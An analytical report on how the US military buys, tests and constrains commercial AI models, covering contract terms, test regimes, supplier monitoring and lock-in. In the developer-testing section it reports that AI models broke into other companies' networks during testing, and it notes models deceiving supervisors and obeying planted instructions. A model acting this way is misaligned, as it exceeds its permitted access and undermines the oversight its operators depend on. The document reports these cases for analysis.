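Meta and Google emphasized national security in their statements, while OpenAI emphasized it much less in its explanation. A company can make such statements without giving anything up, so a sacrifice would be better evidence of conviction. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than its Pentagon agreement could have paid. The figure is Anthropic's own, published while the company was defending its patriotism, but it still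 suggests that conviction played a larger part at Anthropic than a desire for military revenue.

The order of events rules out some explanations for the policy changes. The firms rewrote their policies before they received the $200 million agreements, so they were not responding to contracts they already held. President Trump's return to office cannot explain the changes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in 2024, though it may have influenced Google, which acted weeks after its chief executive attended the inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Military interest, competition and talk of a race with China all grew over the same period, so timing cannot show which of them prompted the changes. Internal emails might show this if they recorded what executives were worried about in the weeks before each change.

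### Whether military changes reach civilian products

OpenAI and Google loosened rules that applied to everyone. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" to allow work such as DARPA's, which lifted the ban for every customer, including foreign armed forces. Google's principles also cover the whole company. Anthropic and Meta kept their general bans and made exceptions for particular governments, so those exceptions did not automatically apply to anyone else.

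Since it launched Claude Gov, Anthropic has made its public rules on weapons more detailed while removing restrictions for the Pentagon. The public rules used to forbid using Claude to make weapons and "other systems designed to cause harm", according to *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. In August 2025 the company added specific kinds of especially dangerous weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. It forbids the public to use Claude for battlefield management or to develop software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement".

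There is no comparable evidence about the models themselves. Changes could spread from a military model to a civilian one if the same engineers work on both or if the firm reuses training data. The published wording of the 2025 agreements refers to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for military problems and does not limit this to separate military versions. Some of these changes might be welcome, such as a better ability to recognize harmless questions about weapons.

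Outside researchers could look for such an effect by giving each new commercial model the same prompts and recording how often it refuses. Özden cites tests in which a recent commercial Claude model broke its constitution only 2 percent of the time under sustained attempts to trick it. That result is reassuring about one model but cannot show a trend. Even a clear fall in refusals would be hard to attribute to the Pentagon, because civilian customers also complain when a model refuses reasonable requests.

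In the only documented case of a safeguard causing trouble outside the setting it was designed for, limits meant for the public got in the way of government staff at the CDC. The closest case to military pressure weakening civilian safety is the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the company's models generally. Anthropic announced the change on the day that news of Hegseth's pressure emerged, but it blamed competition, and a company would probably need longer than a day to rewrite its main safety policy.

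## Who tests military AI before it is used

A model that refuses fewer requests will attempt more military tasks, but it may not do them any better. Armed forces use a formal process called test and evaluation to check whether a system works and is safe. They developed it for weapons, and much of it does not apply to general-purpose models that summarize reports or sort intelligence.

### Four steps to the field

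Suppose a company builds software that helps a drone recognize tanks. The company first tests it on its own images and computers. Government engineers then run developmental tests to see whether it meets the technical requirements, such as recognizing 95 percent of tanks from two kilometers away. Next, ordinary soldiers use the drone in operational tests under realistic conditions, while an opposing team hides its tanks under nets and sets out decoys. Finally, officials decide whether to make the drone available for real operations.

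Operational tests can catch failures that developmental tests miss. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), a fact sheet from a government watchdog group, explains that operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. For example, a drone's software might recognize 95 percent of tanks but raise so many false alarms that soldiers switch it off.

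| Step | Autonomous weapon | General-purpose model on an office or intelligence network |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The contract usually sets requirements | Mostly the developer's choice |
| Government developmental tests | Directive 3000.09 requires them | Depends on the program |
| Operational tests | Directive 3000.09 requires them | May be no more than a pilot with real users |
| Approval | Legal review, and usually two reviews by senior officials | Security authorization, then a decision by the organization that will use it |

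Other transaction agreements can leave out any duty to share test results with the government, and a prototype that troops use only in experiments needs no approval for fielding. However, Directive 3000.09 requires testing of autonomous weapons under any kind of Pentagon contract, and a prototype counts as fielded once troops have it for real operations. The parties to a prototype agreement have much more freedom to decide how much to test a general-purpose model.

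### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone that searches an area for any tank to attack is therefore autonomous, while one that an operator sends against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous.

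Both kinds must pass developmental and operational tests, including tests against opponents who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. They must also test later changes to make sure critical safety features still work. The directive calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels" and notes that a weapon could reach the lowest possible risk only by never attacking.

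Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the testing plans are adequate. In the second, they check the test results, the operators' training and a completed legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, as are some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover the testing requirements. Congress must be told of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

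As of 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Whether a weapon needs the review depends largely on how officials classify it, and the categories can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

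President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, but had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

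### Models that are not weapons

The directive applies only to weapons, so it excludes most of what commercial AI firms sell. It also excludes cyber capabilities, which means its testing rules would not apply to Claude Gov in offensive cyber operations, a use that Anthropic's government policy allowed.

Software that helps people choose targets is harder to classify. Suppose a model ranks 200 buildings as possible targets, an officer approves 20 of them, and aircraft bomb those. The military has tested the aircraft and the bombs, but it may not treat the model as part of a weapon, even though an error in the ranking could kill people, as a faulty bomb could. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a chain of software that finds targets and directs attacks on them should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would apply to AI agents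 that propose courses of action to commanders.

This uncertainty affects commercial AI firms more than the rules on autonomous drones do, because the military already uses their models in the Maven Smart System. An officer's approval gives some protection against a bad ranking, but not much if the officer has a minute to assess each building and no other source of information.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. They call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Testers can measure how well a model summarizes maintenance records, but they cannot test it on everything the law permits. A department that buys a model for "any lawful use" therefore still has to divide its work into particular tasks before it can test the model properly.

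### What a security authorization covers

Before a model can run on a government network, officials check that it will keep data safe. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, covers areas including encryption, login controls and the provider's response to break-ins. The Pentagon has further requirements for sensitive and classified data. If an official accepts the remaining security risk, they grant the product an "authority to operate".

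Passing these security checks does not show that a model gives correct answers. A model could pass every one and still invent a troop movement in an intelligence summary. Buyers can easily mistake the approval for evidence of accuracy, because a vendor can truthfully advertise its product as "authorized for government use."

In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to speed up "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's security authorization, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A server that is secure for the Army is probably secure for the Navy too, so reciprocity makes sense for data protection. It would make less sense for reliability, because a model that summarizes Army maintenance records well may misread Navy sonar reports.

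### What AI developers test for

Before releasing a model, a leading developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people supervising it. The developer also measures general abilities such as coding and mathematics. Developers designed the safety tests mainly to protect the public from misuse and loss of control. A commander could not learn from either kind of test how often the model mistakes a field hospital for a barracks in drone footage.

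The two kinds of testing overlap a little. A model that deceives its supervisors would be a poor choice for intelligence analysis, and one that follows instructions hidden in a document could be misled by an enemy who plants the document. But a model could pass all of its developer's safety tests because it is bad at making weapons, and also be bad at reading maps.

A developer cannot easily do the military's testing alone, because it usually lacks the classified data, trained users and knowledge of enemy tactics that a realistic test needs. The 2025 agreements let the Pentagon share some of these with the companies, and also have the companies forecast risks.

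Developers' tests can go wrong. The AI Now Institute points to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, takes this as a reason to doubt that the companies should help design the government's protections. But the tests were also useful, because the companies learned something alarming about their models that a buyer would want to know.

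### How many trials are enough

If a model makes a serious error in a fraction p of its answers, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to make this chance 5 percent or less. For small error rates, that works out at about

n = 3/p

If a system completes 300 trials without an error, its error rate is probably below 1 percent, and if it completes 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. If it makes one error, testers need about 4,700 trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

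Even a serious error rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. At that rate, an intelligence office that produces 100,000 summaries a month could have 100 serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 error-free trials.

If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each summary, checking 3,000 would take 1,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about six people. Checking 30,000 in the same month would take about 60 people. Software can do some of the checking, but someone has to test that software too.

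The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use. A model that summarizes 3,000 peacetime reports without error may do worse in a war, when reports are hurried, contradictory and sometimes planted by the enemy. An enemy who finds a kind of document that the model misreads will produce more of it, so the error rate in combat can be far higher than in testing.

### Why firms and officials may test too little

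The developer of a model knows more about its weaknesses than the buyer does. Independent tests can reduce this imbalance, and how much a buyer will pay for them depends partly on its attitude to risk. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as

E − λσ

where E is the average expected return, σ is how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a model has an expected value of $10 million, σ is $6 million and λ is 0.5. The model is worth $7 million to the buyer. If testing reduces σ to $2 million, the model is worth $9 million, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to $2 million for the tests. Testing is worth still more if the buyer can reject a model that fails.

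A buyer who mainly wants the newest model would pay little for reassurance, so its λ is close to zero. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when there is excitement about AI. If so, developers have the least reason to prove that their products are reliable when governments are buying the most.

Competition can also discourage testing. Suppose two firms want a contract that would bring $20 million in profit. The Pentagon will choose whichever firm delivers first, or pick at random if they deliver at the same time. An extra month of military testing costs $2 million, but a winner that skips it can expect to lose $8 million from later failures.

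If both firms test, each can expect to make $8 million, which is 20/2 − 2. If both skip the tests, each can expect $6 million, which is (20 − 8)/2. But if only one skips them, it wins the contract and makes $12 million, while the other loses $2 million. Each firm does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both end up with $6 million instead of $8 million. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring both firms to pass the same test before it awards the contract.

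Frequent updates make the problem worse, because test results apply only to the version tested. A new version may be better on average but worse at one military task. Testers can easily rerun old tests, but they need to keep some of the questions secret from suppliers. In his June memorandum, Trump directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would then at least know when to retest.

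### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests and gives a second opinion on whether weapons work, but the armed services run most of the tests themselves. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons.

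*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the office's remaining staff had taken on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know well. Staff told the auditors that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding.

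GAO also gives figures for the office's workload:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs under oversight | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The office had about three programs for each civilian position before the staff cuts and nearly four in January 2026, even after dropping a third of its programs. Several factors led it to drop programs, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction.

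Its budget has also faced cuts. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a June 2025 USNI News report of an 80 percent cut. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. It also describes a Senate proposal to write testing requirements into law.

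Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe. That is more plausible for a new truck, which the Army knows how to test, than for autonomous weapons, for which Directive 3000.09 relies on the office to set standards for realistic tests and to decide what further testing some software changes need. Most general-purpose models were probably never on the office's list, so the cuts affect them mainly by leaving fewer people to develop better tests.

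A separate GAO report, published in October 2026, found problems with the Pentagon's oversight of AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials told the auditors that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognize targets or see through camouflage. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post about what appears to be the same audit, reports that the AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

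### Thirty days from release to use

In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. "This shall be a primary procurement criterion for ..." he wrote, as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The office must also report monthly on how quickly its main projects deploy AI, according to Holland & Knight.

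The 30 days start at the model's public release, so a developer can do its own tests beforehand without missing the deadline. But unless the supplier gives government testers early access, they have at most a month to test the model on military tasks, and part of that month will go to installing it on secure networks.

The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" for its Barrier Removal Board to address, so the board could waive some testing requirements. The team that removes these barriers is in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under Directive 3000.09, the same under secretary oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons. An official with both jobs can judge which tests are useful, but will also be tempted to dismiss inconvenient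 ones as pointless.

### When speed is worth the risk

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. He said that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." Troops who wait for a new model must keep using the old one or do the work by hand, which also leads to mistakes. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has historically failed to use AI to its full potential. Trump's June memorandum says America's competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight.

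The argument is strongest where users would notice a bad model quickly. Suppose an office produces 100,000 summaries a month with a model that makes serious errors in 1 percent of them. A new version has a 90 percent chance of halving that rate, but a 10 percent chance of raising it to 5 percent because it misreads military abbreviations. The expected number of errors over the next three months depends on what the office does:

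| Choice | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 3,000 |
| Switch at once, and nobody notices if the new model is bad | 2,850 |
| Test for a month, then switch if the new model is good | 2,100 |
| Switch at once, and go back after a week if it is bad | 1,750 |

Switching at once is best if users would catch the problem within a week. If they wouldn't, a month of testing would prevent 750 errors. The test could be simple, since a few hundred trials would distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

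Hegseth is probably right that the military should quickly adopt new models for drafting emails or writing code that engineers will check, and fix problems as they appear. The case is much weaker for choosing targets. Officers may not learn for months, or ever, that a building they struck was a school, and going back to the old model would not undo the harm to the people inside.

Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI. Commanders can bear that responsibility only if they know how often the model fails at the task they are giving it. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October and to plan a test range for national security uses. Both would help,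 but applying a standard method still takes people and time, and the 30-day target is the same whether a model drafts emails or ranks military targets.

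## How much control a supplier keeps over military use

To limit how the Pentagon uses its model, a supplier has to be able to detect uses it objects to and stop them. Both are hard on a classified network, where only people with security clearances can see the work and the government controls what data goes in and out.

### What a supplier can see and stop

A contract restriction gives a supplier grounds to complain about a violation, but does not enable the supplier to detect or stop one. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the law on such disputes, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If the military gets the model through another company's product, the limits on its use may be in a contract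 between the two companies that the government never signed.

A supplier may never learn that its tools were used on a classified network in a way it would object to. An American airstrike on the first day of the war with Iran killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

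A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so immediately, even on a network the developer cannot reach. But it can judge only from the request and any attached files, so a user can often avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose. The developer also cannot see refusals on such a network, so it cannot tell whether its training is preventing abuse or blocking analysts' legitimate questions.

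A developer that hosts its own model can usually record requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. Classified work runs on separate, government-approved servers, where the developer sees only what the government allows. Claude Gov's monitoring software, for example, scored prompts for risk but did not show Anthropic the scores.

Engineers on site can see more because they have clearances and work alongside the users. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The engineers are there mainly to help the military use the system. An engineer who notices a forbidden use can raise it with an officer but has no authority to halt an operation. Secrecy rules generally prevent engineers from telling colleagues without clearances what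 they saw, and those colleagues may include the executives able to end the contract.

Engineers couldn't read most of the requests. The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, handled "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Twenty million prompts in five months would be about 130,000 a day, and reading them all at one a minute would take about 280 people working eight-hour days. If software flagged 1 percent as suspicious, three people could read those. Engineers can therefore do much more to enforce limits with access to monitoring software.

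A developer can change what a model will do by updating it. Civilian customers can be given a stricter filter overnight, but on a classified network the government has to install the new version, and President Trump's June memorandum also calls for government approval of any material change. Withholding updates probably gives the developer more influence than issuing restrictive ones. The installed version would keep working, but a department that wants new models within 30 days of release would soon notice it was falling behind.

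A supplier that withdraws its model stops every use, including those it approves of, but only after the use that prompted the withdrawal. Withdrawal may also be impossible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have invoked "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier whose model runs on government servers may also have no way to switch it off.

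### OpenAI's February agreement and March revision

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published extracts from the contract the next day. The published terms allow the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement protects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of the models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

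OpenAI enforces these limits in several ways. The models run only in cloud data centers, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards, which it calls its "safety stack". These include classifiers, programs that sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

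The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information" but did not mention data the government buys. According to Axios' *Scoop*, that would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers available. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. The wording OpenAI published on 2 March states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans and rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" using commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not yet signed it.

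OpenAI argues that it can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could because it can check for violations itself. Anthropic had loosened Claude Gov's safeguards and relied mainly on contractual promises. OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the current rules would still apply to its models even if the government later relaxed them.

Tillipman mainly objects that the limits OpenAI accepted depend on existing laws and policies, which the Pentagon interprets. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about what those rules mean, the Pentagon can act on its own reading while OpenAI disputes it. Anthropic reportedly wanted similar limits written as explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

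The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons. The published clause stops the system from independently directing them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As Warren pointed out to Hegseth, no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after testing and, usually, senior review. The clause therefore adds no requirement for human control beyond those already in the rules. The promise to freeze the rules is also hard to find in this part of the text, because the directive's 2023 date appears in a sentence about testing but not in the one about human control.

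Cloud-only hosting restricts military use more than the law does. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which is often true because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link. But a model in a data center could send orders while the link worked, or choose targets before the aircraft took off. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI's models were due to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for a drone swarm in the Pentagon contest that Google left. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. The project does not clearly break the limit on fully autonomous weapons, because a person would still give the commands, but a model can evidently be part of a weapon system without running on the weapon.

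The argument that the revised agreement only restates existing law is weaker on surveillance. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' phone-location data without warrants, and that its lawyers approved the practice. On a natural reading, the March wording forbids using OpenAI's models to deliberately track Americans with such data, even though the Pentagon considers the practice lawful.

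The critics' doubts about the rest of the wording are reasonable. The new clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could take to mean that any lawful surveillance remains allowed. The word "intentionally" may also allow incidental collection, in which an agency gathers information about Americans while investigating foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance" at all. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published text does leave the word undefined. He also doubts that the contract excludes the National Security Agency. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this exclusion but did not include it in the contract language it quoted.

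The safeguards could matter more than the wording because they can block a request before anyone argues about whether it is legal. But the extracts don't make clear what happens if the safeguards block something lawful. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would respond, since it calls for models free from policy constraints on lawful military use. Altman told employees he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI if it had the best models, "even if our safety stack annoys them". That protection would last only while OpenAI's models were good enough for the government to tolerate the safeguards.

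OpenAI says its setup lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. If so, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In its published account, OpenAI does not explain which employees can see the monitoring results on a classified network or what they may do about them. The section on "System Oversight" that the government blacked out may contain this information.

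### The Google and xAI agreements

Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April, amending its existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to them. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) confirms the amendment, but the contract wording comes from a report by The Information. xAI reached its agreement in February, and even less is public about its terms.

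| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | Unpublished |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where existing rules require a human | "Should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Unpublished |
| Safeguards | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request | "Mutually agreed", but unpublished |
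| Source of the terms | Extracts from OpenAI | Press reports | An official's description |

Google's wording on weapons is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly includes target selection. But "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not", and the phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case the contract would permit mass surveillance with enough supervision. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reports. In a statement to the Washington Examiner, quoted in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google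 defended the arrangement as access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms".

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that cite existing law and include agreed safety mechanisms. He described this as the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. xAI may still have agreed to weaker safeguards than OpenAI. Altman predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but this was a rival's guess, and the contract isn't public.

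### Lock-in and hold-up

Once the Pentagon has built its work around a model, replacing it takes time and money. Economists call this dependence lock-in. Using the other side's dependence to extract better terms is called hold-up. The most a supplier can demand before the Pentagon does better by switching is

(V₁ − V₂) + K

where V₁ is the value of its model to the Pentagon after paying the current price, V₂ is the value of the best alternative after paying for it, and K is the cost of switching.

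Suppose a supplier's model is worth $100 million to the Pentagon over the life of a contract and a rival's is worth $90 million. Before either is installed, the supplier can demand at most $10 million more than the rival. Once its model is installed, if switching would cost the Pentagon $60 million, the supplier can demand up to $70 million more. It could take this as a higher price or as a restriction on military use. The Pentagon would now accept a restriction that reduces the model's value by $40 million, although it would have chosen the rival if the supplier had insisted on that restriction at the start.

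The Pentagon can do the same to a supplier. Suppose a firm spends $30 million on a secure version of its model that it can't sell elsewhere, expecting to receive $50 million and spend another $10 million running it. Before it commits, the firm needs at least $40 million to break even. Once it has spent the $30 million, it is better off continuing for any payment above $10 million, so the Pentagon can cut the price or demand concessions worth up to $40 million. This pressure works well against a small defense start-up but not against a firm the size of Google, which can write off $30 million.

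Anthropic and the Pentagon each had some reason to accuse the other of hold-up in their dispute. The Pentagon worried that a supplier could disable a model during an operation. Anthropic had already built Claude Gov when the Pentagon demanded new terms, and it was trying to keep restrictions the Pentagon had previously accepted. But the two sides were also negotiating a follow-up deal for classified networks, and a customer may reasonably ask for different terms in a new deal.

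The effort to replace Claude gives some idea of K. In March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that month that the military had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials were close to completing the move on classified systems. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The work ran up to two months late because several systems relied on Claude.

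Toh and Mullins, writing three weeks later, doubted that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology or found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so the BBC's account is better evidence of the situation in October. Replacing Claude took about seven months, which is a serious disruption during a war but short compared with the 20 years that the Pentagon may depend on an aircraft's maker.

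Palantir probably has more leverage over the Pentagon than Anthropic had. It owns the Maven Smart System, although taxpayers helped pay for its development. The platform combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. The Pentagon can replace Anthropic's Claude with another model and keep the platform, but to replace the platform it would have to move the data, reconnect the sensors and retrain the users.

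Cloud hosting can create similar dependence. Toh and Mullins cite a 2025 report in The Register that the Navy could not move a custom-built system off Microsoft's Azure cloud without rebuilding it. Models with similar interfaces are easier to replace than the software and data around them, so platform owners may keep their bargaining power longer than AI developers do.

### Buying from several suppliers

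The Pentagon can reduce lock-in by keeping a second model ready. In the earlier example, this might cut the switching cost from $60 million to $5 million, so the first supplier could demand at most $15 million instead of $70 million. The Pentagon might consider this worthwhile even if doing so cost $20 million.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Pentagon's statement, the companies would deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The networks are Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and the more sensitive Impact Level 7.

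The list overstated how much choice the Pentagon had at the time. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were still finalizing their contracts, and DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether all eight had permission to operate on the classified networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly useful for hosting, and Nvidia is best known for chips, so they are not all direct substitutes for OpenAI or Google. Warren noted in July that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. The list still included three established developers of leading models, which is enough to make a threat to switch suppliers credible.

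Buying from several suppliers also weakens usage restrictions, because if OpenAI's safeguards block a task, the Pentagon can give it to Google or xAI. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". She considers this pressure a misuse of the negotiations. But a government could want several suppliers even if it agreed with all their restrictions, because any one might go bankrupt, suffer a cyberattack or fall behind technically.

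Carril and Duggan studied what happens when a buyer has fewer choices by comparing markets that the defense mergers of the 1990s affected to different degrees. They measured concentration in 97 of these markets from 1985 to 2001 by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. When firms with shares a and b merge, this measure rises by 2ab if nothing else changes. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of the guided-missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the merger should have raised concentration there by about 0.02. In the weapons category, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent but Lockheed had almost nothing, so the expected change was close to zero.

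Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two firms with market shares of 10 percent each would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, and the share spent through cost-reimbursement contracts by about 5 points. As a check, they looked for the same changes in markets that a blocked merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected, and did not find them.

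Carril and Duggan found no clear evidence that mergers raised prices. Total spending fell in the more concentrated markets relative to others, though the contract data don't show the price of each item. They also compared 118 major weapons programs run by merging firms with 76 run by other firms. After allowing for differences between the programs, they estimate that mergers raised total program costs by 1 to 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison could miss a cost increase that affected every firm in the industry.

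Carril and Duggan infer that the Pentagon's buying power kept prices stable. If so, losing a rival supplier would probably hurt the Pentagon more in AI than it did in missiles, because it has much less power over OpenAI and Google. The remaining developers could demand usage restrictions as well as higher prices, and could do without the contract if the Pentagon refused.

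## How government can penalize a supplier that refuses terms

The Pentagon has little leverage as a customer over an AI developer that barely needs its money, but the government has other ways to penalize a supplier. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The government can also order other customers to do the same, or have the supplier's product declared dangerous.

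One test of whether the government is punishing a refusal or just declining to buy is whether the supplier ends up worse off than if it had never dealt with the Pentagon. Losing a contract puts the supplier roughly back where it started, but it is worse off if it also loses the right to sell to other agencies or loses private customers who fear the government.

### The government's options

The government's mildest option is to end the contract or let it run out. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The government can also suspend or debar a contractor, which excludes it from federal work. The rules let the company contest that decision.

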